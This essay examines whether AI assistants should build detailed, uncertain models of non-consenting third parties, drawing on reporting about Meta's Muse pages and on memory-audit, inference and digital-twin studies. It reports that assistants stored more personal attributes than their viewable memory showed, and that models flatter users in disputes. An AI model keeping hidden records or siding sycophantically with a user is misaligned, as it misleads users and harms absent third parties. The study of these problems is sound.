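# Should AI systems hold detailed, uncertain models of people who have not consented?

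## What is an AI assistant's model of someone who is not its user?

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model that answers questions and carries out tasks for its user. The best-known assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Muse, keep information from one conversation to the next, and some can also read a user's mail and calendar. Much of what people write in these places is about other people: a sister's divorce, a manager's temper, a friend who can't eat nuts. An assistant with a memory therefore accumulates facts and guesses about people who never signed up for it. Whether it may do so without their agreement is disputed in ethics and in data protection law. In October 2026, TIME and WIRED gave the dispute a concrete example when they described how Muse keeps a page on each person in a user's life.

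Here, a *third party* is someone other than the user about whom an assistant holds information. A *third-party model* is everything the assistant stores or infers about one third party and can use later. "Model" in this sense means a representation of a person, which may be one line or many pages long, while the language model is the software that produces it.

In a hypothetical case, Ana asks her assistant to move a Thursday meeting to the afternoon, explaining that her colleague Ben has been arriving late and looks tired. The assistant moves the meeting and saves a note to its memory: *Ben, colleague, arrives late, looks tired, may be depressed.* Ben's lateness and tiredness may have another cause, such as a new baby. He doesn't use the assistant and doesn't know the note exists.

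The three claims in that line rest on different evidence. Ana saw Ben arrive late, and she thought his face looked tired. The claim that he may be depressed is an *inference* the system drew from the other two. Someone who opens the file in six months can't tell that Ana supplied the first two claims and the system supplied the third, and only the word "may" indicates any doubt. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), finds such inferences worrying whether or not they are correct, for different reasons. A wrong guess would give Ben a false label, while a correct one would give Ana's assistant a fact about his health that he had kept to himself.

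People also use the word "private" in two senses, one about what information concerns and the other about who can see it. Ben's mood is private in the first sense because it concerns his health. The line about it is private in the second sense if only Ana can see it. A diagnosis pinned to a noticeboard is still a private matter, even though anyone passing can read it. A locked-up list of office phone extensions is private only because access to it is restricted.

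Providers mostly have the second sense in mind. In its launch post, Meta (2026) presents Muse as private because each user's data sit on a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that no other user's agent can reach. Meta's policies forbid the company from looking inside these machines, but SiliconANGLE reported that it technically could, citing Meta vice president David Singleton. Meta plans a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, relays a 404 Media report that Meta rushed to fix a serious vulnerability just before Muse's launch, and adds that it is unclear whether the files on friends and family were among the data at risk. If only Ana can see a record about Ben, the secrecy protects him from gossip but also keeps him from learning that there is anything to object to.

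### The parties and the places of storage

Ana is the user and Ben is the third party. The company that runs the assistant is the provider. Other companies that receive information from the assistant, such as a restaurant-booking site or an outside calendar service, are recipients. Ana has a contract with the provider, but Ben has no agreement with any of these parties and depends on Ana for whatever protection he gets.

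Where the claim about Ben is stored affects what the provider can do with it and what Ana can do about it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, distinguishes three forms of memory. Token-level memory consists of explicit, readable units such as passages of text or database records. Parametric memory is stored in the weights, the numbers that a language model learns in training. Latent memory is held in the hidden states that the model computes while it runs. In Ben's case, it helps to divide token-level memory further into notes that the system writes and conversations that it saves.

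A written note is the easiest kind of model to inspect and change. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for organising an assistant's memory, gives the example of a user called Sarah, whose preference for code examples over prose is stored as a plain sentence. Sarah can read, correct or delete the sentence, and a developer can trace an odd answer back to it. Ana could do the same with the line about Ben, provided the assistant shows her everything it has written.

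In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five commercial assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika) in June and July 2026. They invented two people with distinctive personal details, held long series of conversations in their names, and then questioned each assistant, directly and with adversarial prompts, about what it had retained. The memory that users can view contained on average about 20% fewer personal attributes than the assistants had stored. The stored attributes included family and relationship details, which usually describe a relative or partner as well as the user. These results suggest that Ana's assistant could have stored details about Ben even if she finds none in her memory settings.

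The stored conversation is a second place where information remains, and it holds Ana's message in her own words, without the guess about depression. But many assistants can search old conversations, so the system can find the message and draw the same inference again, even after Ana has deleted the note. Notes and searchable conversations are both *persistent memory*, meaning information an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones.

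If the provider trains future language models on users' conversations, Ana's remark may also affect the models' weights. The effect would be a tiny change spread over billions of numbers, with no separate record that anyone could find and delete. Meta lets Muse's users opt out of such training, so Ana decides whether her message about Ben can be used.

Temporary internal states are the last case. While the language model processes Ana's message, its hidden states may represent Ben as unwell even if the assistant never writes this in a reply or a file. *MAPLE* describes this kind of memory as typically lost when a session ends. Every written inference has to start as such a representation, but the representation itself barely meets the definition of a third-party model because so little of it remains to use later.

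Hu and colleagues also describe how material moves into memory and out again, in three operations. In simplified notation, with M for the memory as it stands and φ for the new material from a conversation:

- Formation: M′ = F(M, φ). The system selects from the new material what may be useful in future and turns it into candidate entries.
- Evolution: M″ = E(M′). It merges the candidates with older entries, settles conflicts and discards what seems of little use.
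- Retrieval: m = R(M″, o, Q). Given what the assistant currently observes, o, and its task, Q, it fetches the relevant entries, m, and the language model acts on them.

Formation picks out Ben's lateness and tiredness and adds the guess. Evolution might combine the new line with an entry from the spring about a deadline he missed, making two unrelated incidents look like a pattern. Retrieval brings the result back months later, when Ana asks who should lead a project. Any of these stages can drop the word "may". The scheme also decides what to keep by how useful it will be to the assistant's work, and doesn't require weighing how an entry could harm the person it describes.

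### Contextual integrity

Ana did nothing strange in mentioning Ben, since colleagues often talk about each other. The stored line may still be objectionable, and writers on AI memory often explain why using *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy, or that every collection of data violates it. Patients who tell doctors their symptoms and tenants who show landlords their finances give up no privacy, because those flows fit the purposes of medicine and renting. But a friend who spreads the details of someone's troubled marriage breaks a norm, even though the friend learned them honestly.

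Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, which calls the information type an "attribute", advises identifying the social setting before filling in the five. Ben's case is set in an office and has three steps to describe. "Recipient" has a broader meaning in this theory than in the list of parties above, covering people and systems as well as companies.

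| Parameter | Ben comes to work | Ana writes to her assistant | The assistant adds "may be depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Sender | Ben, by being seen | Ana | No person; the system generates it |
| Recipient | Ana and others in the room | The assistant, on the provider's computers | The assistant's memory, and later perhaps Ana |
| Information type | Punctuality and appearance | The same, in Ana's words | Health |
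| Transmission principle | Colleagues notice one another in passing | Ana explains why a meeting should move | Available for any later task |

Both the recipient and the principle change between the first column and the second. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. People can see the passers-by who see them, and a camera removes that reciprocity. This is her answer to defenders of the cameras, who argue that passers-by could see the same people anyway. Ben can likewise notice that Ana looks tired, as she can with him, but he can't observe her assistant in return.

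Memory changes the transmission principle further. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) applied contextual integrity to assistants that remember. Its participants had told an assistant about themselves for one purpose and found the information available in every later conversation. The paper calls an assistant's indiscriminate use of a stored fact "over-anchoring". One participant did not mind the assistant knowing about skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about gynaecological health; another wanted nothing medical saved. As users, they had at least some means of telling the assistant this. Ben can't ask for similar exceptions when the assistant stores a remark about him and uses it in later conversations.

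The theory has more trouble with the third column. Nissenbaum describes data as a food chain, in which higher-order data are inferred from lower-order data, and asks whether the norms for the lower kind are enough to govern the higher. In an office they are not. It is acceptable to notice that a colleague is late, but a claim about the colleague's mental health is medical information, which has much stricter norms. The information type changed somewhere between Ana's sentence and the stored line, and no person decided to change it.

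The five parameters show what has changed, but they don't alone settle whether the change is wrong. Judging that requires an established norm, and there is hardly any settled practice for telling software about one's colleagues. The judgment depends largely on whether the assistant's memory is compared to a diary, where Ana may write whatever she likes about Ben, or to a personnel file, where an amateur guess at depression has no place. The memory resembles a diary in that Ana is its main reader, and a personnel file in that it is organised by person, searchable, and ready for use in decisions. It differs from both in that the assistant can add entries itself.

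### How Muse builds its pages

Meta released Muse in the United States in September 2026, and by early October it had about 4 million users. Most of what outsiders know about how it handles third parties comes from its internal instructions, the standing text that directs the language model. Users can open many of the instruction files in Muse's own file browser, and Singleton has said that Meta wants them to be able to. The instructions show what Meta tells the software to do, but not how full or accurate a typical page is.

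A user first connects Meta's Muse to services such as email or Instagram and decides what it may do in each, for instance whether it may only read mail or also send it. Permissions can also be limited to one task, one transaction or a period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). These settings all apply to the user's accounts. If Ana lets Muse read her inbox, it can read Ben's emails to her, and he has no setting to prevent this.

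TIME reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) that every hour Muse updates its files on the user and on the people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The files record how the user and each contact met, what interests they share, what they have quarrelled about, and the "tensions and alliances" within a social group. Muse treats contacts the same way whether or not they use it.

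According to Tech Times UK, WIRED found that Meta's instructions call for "a page for every person in the user's life", including family, partners, friends, colleagues, collaborators and even people the user only follows online. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted the instructions and gave them to the magazine. A page may start sparse and fill up over time, under six headings: Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. Muse is meant to record where people live and what they do, birthdays and anniversaries, past trips, resolved conflicts, and ongoing matters such as a move to a new apartment. It is also meant to record how close the relationship is, what it rests on, how the two people interact and what the relationship appears to need. The Strengthening section is for suggestions to improve the relationship, such as a topic to follow up or a way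 to offer support.

In such a system, Ana's page for Ben might list his job under Facts and his late arrivals under Open Threads. Under Strengthening, it might suggest that she take him for coffee and ask how he is. These entries are invented, but they fit the headings. The suggestion is kind, and a thoughtful friend remembers similar details and has similar ideas without keeping a page.

Meta also instructs Muse to rely only on what the available evidence supports, and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page. This rule is sensible because language models do make things up, and a made-up fact about a real person could do damage for years. How much it would help Ben is less clear. "May be depressed" isn't invented in the ordinary sense, because there is weak evidence for it. Other parts of the instructions ask for interpretation, such as what a friendship "appears to need",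 which people rarely state in an email. TIME found that Muse is also designed to infer goals that users "have not said out loud". The rule therefore excludes fabrication but leaves a good deal of room for guesswork, and the line between the two depends on how the language model interprets its evidence in each case.

At night Muse analyses the day's conversations with the user. According to TIME, the instructions state that Muse agents on many virtual machines "teach each other through shared lessons", after removing users' names and other identifying details. One such lesson is when a nudge from the assistant is most persuasive. A Meta spokesperson said instead that Meta de-identifies what the agents learn and uses it to improve the product as a whole, and does not pass it directly from one machine to another. On either account, information derived from private conversations reaches the provider.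 TIME's example is about users' habits, and its report gives no instance of a lesson about a contact. If there were one, removing the contact's name might not be enough, since a tired colleague with a particular job in a small firm can be recognisable without it.

Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. Its spokesperson replied that Muse remembers what matters most to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that users stay in control and can always tell Muse to forget something, although the original message may remain in the chat. Meta also says that it keeps users' conversations and stored data away from its advertising systems. This partly answers a user's worries, but only the user chooses what to share, so Ben had no say in what Ana shared about him. It is also not obvious that Ana chose to share the information in any strong sense if Muse read it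 in an email while doing another task. Meta's launch post gives a friendlier example, in which Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. Most guests would be glad of that, but a dietary restriction can also reveal a religion or an illness, so even this harmless case involves information that is private in the first sense.

### What an audit of ChatGPT's memories counted

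Muse's instructions describe what it is meant to do. The best evidence of what an assistant has actually stored comes from an older product, ChatGPT, and mostly concerns users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mainly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to a copy of their data and donated that copy. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

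The system itself initiated 96% of the entries. The researchers determined this by searching the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "save" or "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries. The search would have missed requests worded differently, so the system's true share may be a little lower.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o, label the contents. It labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data as European law defines it, and 7% as containing data from the specially protected categories, most often health. It found psychological information in 52%, mostly wishes and goals, and much less often intentions, emotions and beliefs. The psychological labels look fairly solid, since they matched those of human annotators 93% of the time. The personal data labels matched only 74% of the time, so the 28% figure calls for more caution.

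The paper describes 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users said. This figure is the easiest to misread, because it measures overlap in wording between the entries and a user's whole history, including memories saved earlier. The overlap falls to 47% when entries are compared only with the message that prompted them. In a separate test of how well each entry followed from the user's history, GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o rated that note as weakly supported, and going from "looks tired" to "may be depressed" is surely a weaker inference.

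Dash and colleagues did not count third parties. They treat the memories as descriptions of the users, but their prompt for labelling personal data introduced each entry simply as a note about a person. Names appeared in 41% of the entries with personal data, and the paper doesn't separate users' own names from other people's. If Ana had been one of the 80 users, a memory that her colleague Ben feels low could have been counted as personal data and as psychological information without any record that it was about someone else. The grounding test would not have recorded this either. It compares an entry with what the user wrote, so a perfect score for a memory about Ben would mean only that ChatGPT had accurately repeated what Ana said.

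## How accurately can an AI infer facts about a person who never spoke to it?

An assistant can repeat exactly what Ana said about Ben and still be wrong about him. Researchers have often tested whether an AI's claims about a person are true, but mostly in the easier case where the AI reads what that person wrote.

### Inference from a person's own writing

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how accurately nine language models could infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The clues could be slight. In the paper's illustration, someone complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the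 time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It was least accurate on income, at 62.5%.

The score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own judgments, because nobody asked the Reddit users about themselves. The researchers read the comments carefully, labeled each user's attributes, and kept the 1,066 labels about which they were at least "quite certain". Unlike GPT-4, they could see the names of the forums and sometimes search the web. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, so the test covers only the roughly one quarter for which a reader found enough evidence, and gives no accuracy for the rest.

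Three years later the scores are similar, on harder material. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's posts into a graph of places, habits and relationships, with each entry linked to the post it came from, and then searches the graph for one attribute at a time. It scored 86.7% on SynthPAI, a set of invented users and comment histories, and 84.6% on PANDORA, a set of real Reddit histories. The SynthPAI test used 700 labels from 269 users and covered the same eight attributes. The PANDORA test covered only age and sex, for 208 users with almost 94,000 comments in total. Its labels came from "flair", the short tags that users display beside their names, and Khan and colleagues first removed comments that stated age or sex outright.

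Their marking was fairly lenient. An age range counted as correct if it contained the labelled age, and a country could count if it didn't contradict the labelled city. The graph also didn't improve accuracy. The simpler method of Staab and colleagues, run on the same language model, scored 88.7% on SynthPAI and 92.1% on PANDORA, although it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it. The graph's advantage is that it shows which posts a guess came from. A typical PANDORA prediction cited about 3% of a user's posts. But when the researchers deleted the cited posts for 30 users with correct predictions, the system still got 73% of the answers right, because people give similar clues in other posts. These tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and current ones may well do better.

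People are also poor at noticing what can be inferred from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults snippets from SynthPAI and asked which attributes a language model could infer from them. They did little better than chance. If Ana is like them, she won't reliably notice what can be inferred about her from her messages, and I see no reason to expect her to be better at noticing what can be inferred about Ben.

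### One-sided evidence

The figures above don't apply to Ben, but Ana is sometimes at least as good a source as his own writing. She knows his job and probably the town he lives in, and if she mentions them, the assistant doesn't have to infer them. Claims about what he is like or how he feels are less reliable.

A Reddit user writes about whatever interests him, on good days and bad ones. Ana writes about Ben when he affects her plans. Suppose he is late on 10% of working days, and she mentions him to her assistant on half of the days when he is late but on only 1% of the days when he is on time. The share of her mentions that report lateness is then:

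(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.050 / 0.059 ≈ 85%

An assistant that treated these mentions as a fair sample would conclude that Ben is nearly always late. More messages wouldn't help, because the share would stay around 85%. To correct for the bias, the assistant would need to know how often Ana mentions Ben on each kind of day, and her messages don't contain that information. When she doesn't mention him, the assistant can't tell whether he arrived early or was on holiday. Checking the assistant's memory against what Ana wrote, as Dash and colleagues did with ChatGPT's memories, can't reveal the error, because everything she wrote may be true.

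Ana also interprets what she sees. She thought Ben looked tired, but a colleague who liked him less might have written that he looked bored. If Ana and Ben have quarrelled, the assistant has only her side, and a tendency to agree with its user would make the bias worse.

Ben can't contradict any of this. When an assistant gets Ana wrong, she is likely to notice and say so. A mistake about Ben will be noticed only if Ana knows better, and on a subject like his mood she may not. She could even come to believe the assistant's guess and mention his "depression" in a later message, which would then look like new evidence.

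### Predicting people from those around them

Some older research comes closer to Ben's position. A *shadow profile* is one that a social network could build of someone without an account, using what its members disclose. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) showed that a substantial proportion of the relationships between people who had never joined could be deduced from members' confirmed friendships and email contacts.

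*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) extended the idea to personal traits, using data from the defunct social network Friendster. The researchers divided its users into insiders and outsiders and treated the outsiders as if they had never signed up. They assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of the insiders had shared their contact lists, removed the other insiders' links to outsiders, and tried to predict each outsider's sexual orientation from the remaining data.

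Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, used the stages of Friendster's growth to predict sexual orientation and relationship status. This was possible because both traits follow regular patterns in who is friends with whom. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and the two effects multiplied each other. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* notes that Garcia showed what platforms could do, not that they build such profiles. The result suggests that avoiding assistants protects Ben less as more of his colleagues use them, though a method that beats chance across a whole network can still be wrong about him.

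The most striking number in this literature is 95%, and it is easy to misread. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, collected about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most. They then calculated how well an ideal algorithm could predict the next word a user would write. Their starting point is the entropy rate, h, which is the average uncertainty about the next word, measured in bits. An entropy rate of h bits leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among 2^h equally likely words. For a typical user h was about 6.6 bits given the user's own earlier posts, or roughly 97 words out of a vocabulary of about 5,000. A result called Fano's inequality converts this into a ceiling, Π, on the probability of guessing the next word correctly. With V for the number of words in the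 vocabulary, Π is the solution of:

h = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(V − 1)

The average ceiling on accuracy was about 53%. Bagrow and colleagues then replaced each user's past posts with those of the user's contacts. With a single contact, the ceiling ranged from 0 to 60%, but with eight or nine contacts it matched the ceiling from the user's own past posts. Extrapolated to an unlimited number of contacts, the ceiling was 60.8%. Adding the user's own posts raised it only to 64.0%, so the contacts' posts alone reached 95% of the combined ceiling.

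The 95% is a ratio between two ceilings on how accurately words can be guessed, not the share of facts about someone that friends' posts reveal. Much of it doesn't depend on friendship, since people who write in the same language about the same news use many of the same words. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with random strangers, the ceiling still reached 51.2%. Real contacts still supply 9.6 of the 12.8 points available above that level, or about three quarters. That contribution takes several contacts, though, and Ana is only one. A provider that pooled the accounts of nine of Ben's colleagues would be much closer to Bagrow's setting than Ana's assistant is. Meta's separate virtual machines, if they work as the company describes, should prevent such pooling for Muse's pages.

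Another experiment tested how well a person's traits can be inferred from what other people say to them. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, collected public tweets addressed to people who had stated a trait, such as their religion, on their profiles or in their tweets. Each person had received at least 100 tweets. The researchers trained one set of classifiers on these incoming tweets and another on the people's own tweets. The first four rows of the table give F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Higher F1 scores are better. The last row gives the squared error in years, where lower is better.

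| Trait | Same guess for everyone | Own tweets | Tweets from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68.4 | 70.4 | 77.6 |
| Religion | 9.7 | 25.9 | 36.2 |
| Diet | 17.0 | 31.2 | 31.9 |
| Extroversion | 78.7 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Age | 38.1 | 17.2 | 28.8 |

Inferences from other people's messages were more accurate than inferences from the person's own messages on gender and religion, but clearly less accurate on age. The advantage on gender is perhaps because friends open with words like "bro" or "ladies". The paper's abstract lists personality among the traits that could be inferred accurately, but on extroversion, the only personality trait tested, the gain over giving everyone the same answer was 0.4 points. The extroversion result is the least encouraging, and the most relevant to a note about Ben's state of mind.

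Even the gender result may depend on the setting. *Recipient Profiling* (Bórquez, Keller and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to predict the gender of the person addressed in telephone calls, film dialogue and tennis interviews. The models beat chance on all three, but when they were tested on a different kind of conversation from the one they were trained on, most scored between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. The models were small by today's standards. They also read messages addressed to the person being profiled, who could reply, whereas Ana writes about Ben to someone else.

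### Simulating a particular person

Ana might also ask her assistant how Ben would react to some news, which requires it to predict his behaviour. Researchers have tested such predictions with *digital twins*, language models that answer questions as a specific individual would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then received different kinds of material about each person and answered survey questions in that person's place. The participants answered the questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later, since people don't always agree with their earlier selves. A revised version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reports these results for 150 questions from the General Social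 Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Basis for the answer | Matches with the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

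A much higher figure, 85%, comes from an earlier version of this study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is a share of people's own consistency, not a raw rate of agreement. On the same kind of scale, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites 83% for the interviews and 74% for demographic details alone. This scale raises every method's score. A rule that ignores the person and always picks the most common answer gets about 75% on it (59.3 divided by 79.5).

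The self-written paragraph is perhaps the most useful row for Ben's case, because an assistant's page about him is likely to resemble it more than a two-hour interview, although Ben didn't write the page. Predictions based on the paragraph were no more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Its short length may not be the main reason, however. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Unlike Ana's assistant, which has never asked Ben anything, their interviewer had asked people directly about their lives and opinions.

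What people said about themselves helped to predict other things they would say about themselves, but not their behaviour in economic games played for real money. With both interviews and surveys, the average error for the games was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

Another large test found much weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and compared their responses with those of "twins", language models given each person's earlier answers. They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin answering 6 where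 the human answered 5 on a seven-point scale would get 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic details and 0.734 for a language model told nothing about the person. The correlation between twins and humans was 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics alone. The hundreds of answers thus helped a little in ranking people against each other but hardly at all in predicting any one person's responses. Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results.

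The studies disagree partly because they used different questions. In Park's study, the interview stated the answer to about one survey item in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten. Peng and colleagues chose many tasks that were new and further from the original data. The two groups also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's study compared a person's answers with the twin's across many questions, so a twin could score higher by predicting what most people think. Their own method takes one question at a time and measures how well the twins' answers distinguish one person from another.

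Some of the gap between the Peng and Park results may be real progress. In Peng's study, the twins' answers were closer to the language model's generic answers than to those of the people they imitated. In the revised Park study, twins built from interviews and surveys matched the person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a generic simulation. So, at least on attitudes, a newer model with rich material about a person can produce answers specific to that person.

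Other work from 2026 is less favourable. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that digital twins could reproduce average human effects but gave little information about which people departed from the average. They note that randomly shuffling a set of predictions among the participants would leave the group result unchanged. That may be good enough for a market researcher, but it would be no use to Ana. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (*Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, 2026) had language models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire from people's Facebook posts. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than with no text at all, and they often placed people with very high or very low scores near the middle. GPT-4 and the other models tested are old, but ordinary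 posts are closer than an interview to what an assistant usually has, and a model of Ben is most likely to fail on whatever is unusual about him.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how accurately an assistant infers facts about people it knows only through what one user says about them. Their subjects wrote the text themselves, answered the questions, received the messages, or appeared in the data of many friends.

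A direct test would recruit users willing to let an assistant build pages about their contacts from their messages, and contacts who agree to this. The assistant would see only the users' messages. The contacts would give researchers checkable facts such as job and diet, a few weeks of records of habits such as arrival times, and answers to standard questionnaires on personality and mood, taken twice, two weeks apart. Researchers would check the assistant's claims against this information, scoring claims the user had stated separately from those the assistant had inferred, and record how confident the assistant was in each.

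The researchers would need to compare the assistant's scores with those from the most common answer, a guess based on age and occupation, and, most importantly, the user's own guess. If the assistant's guesses about Ben's mood are no more accurate than Ana's, they add no information but still leave a permanent record. To measure how one-sided the pages are, the researchers could recruit contacts who each know two of the users, such as a friend and a manager, and compare the two pages about each contact. Where the pages contradict each other on a yes-or-no claim, at least one is wrong. Finally, the contacts would read their pages and mark what they dispute.

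Asking for consent would distort the result, since people who agree to take part are probably on good terms with the user. The most slanted pages are likely to describe former partners, rivals and colleagues the user is quarrelling with, and these people would have good reason to refuse. The experiment would therefore probably make assistants look more accurate than they are.

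## Why might an assistant need detailed models of other people?

An assistant needs a reason to form a model of Ben, since that model may well be wrong. Defenders can offer four reasons. The model could make the assistant more useful to Ana, fairer to Ben, and less likely to harm him. The fourth reason is that people form models of one another all day without asking, so it isn't obvious why software should have to ask.

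Each argument could justify either of two practices. The assistant can think about Ben while it answers one question and keep nothing afterwards, or it can keep a file on him for later conversations. Anyone arguing for the file has to show why what Ana tells the assistant in each conversation isn't enough.

### Usefulness to the user

Suppose Ana tells her assistant in March that Ben can't eat nuts, and in October she asks it for a dinner menu for six people, including Ben. Meta gives a similar example, in which an assistant remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. This is the strongest case for keeping a file on Ben, because Ana may forget to repeat the fact and he could end up in hospital.

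A letter to a grieving friend is different because Ana knows that she is writing to someone in mourning. The assistant needs to know who died, how close the friend was to that person, and whether the friend would welcome religious words, but Ana can put all of this in her request. A file on the friend would save her some typing and perhaps remind her of the anniversary of the death a year later.

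Mediation requires the most knowledge of other people, though it may need the least memory of them. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), human sellers argued with a buyer played by an AI. One condition had no mediator, and in another a language model followed the conversation and could step in. Such a mediator reads both sides' messages as they arrive, so it can work without a file on either side.

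Evidence that stored models help comes mainly from systems that model the user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that observes a user's screen and stores short statements about that user, each with a confidence score. The paper's examples often include other people. Gumbo, an assistant built on the program, detected a friend's wedding invitation on the first author's screen and found a place to rent a suit within the author's budget. Five participants ran Gumbo for five days and found a fair number of its suggestions useful, and two asked to keep it. The trial was small and didn't separate the value of information about friends and collaborators from that of everything else on the screen.

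Negotiation allows a cleaner test, since researchers can set what each side wants and check whether a language model works it out. Meta also advertises that Muse can negotiate for its user, for instance to get more for a car. The results so far are discouraging. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 simulated negotiations, nearly all of which ended in a deal. The deals wasted 20.5% of the total value available to the two sides, and in 76.6% of them the negotiators missed the one issue where both wanted the same thing.

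Even a correct model of the other side may not help much in a negotiation. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models with information about their counterpart's preferences didn't reliably gain a bargaining advantage. Training may change that. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) points out that a language model rewarded only for good deals learns about its counterpart indirectly. The paper therefore trains small language models separately to infer what the counterpart wants and to predict how it will respond to a planned move.

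A sceptic can say that the convincing examples hardly need a detailed model. The nut allergy is one line that somebody stated outright, and it requires no guess about Ben's mood or history of his quarrels. Defenders can reply that nobody knows in advance which details will matter, and that a thoughtful friend is useful because of the things nobody thought to list. This reply has some merit, but it would justify recording almost anything about anyone, and the negotiation studies give little reason to expect that more inference will bring better help. Usefulness is a good reason to keep a short file of stated, practical facts, but it gives little reason to do more with guesses about character or feelings than consider them when Ana asks.

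### Fairness to the absent person

When Ana asks for advice about Ben, her question often includes a judgment of him. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to approach a "difficult coworker". An assistant that answers with tips has accepted that the coworker is difficult. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of a language model to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Across 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, eight language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies, compared with 60% for human advisers.

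Siding with the user also doesn't depend on who is right. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave four chatbots each story twice, once from each party's point of view, and counted how often a chatbot cleared both parties. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of conflicts through its developer interface, but in only 43% through its consumer app. ChatGPT's rate, by contrast, was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. The chatbots had to answer with a bare verdict, so they couldn't assign shared blame. Still, the results suggest that an assistant that clears Ana would quite often have cleared Ben if he had asked instead.

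One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young American adults, worried that "AI can have bias in your favor".

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on users' relationships in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's conduct. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing something about themselves. The table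 compares people who received approval with people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
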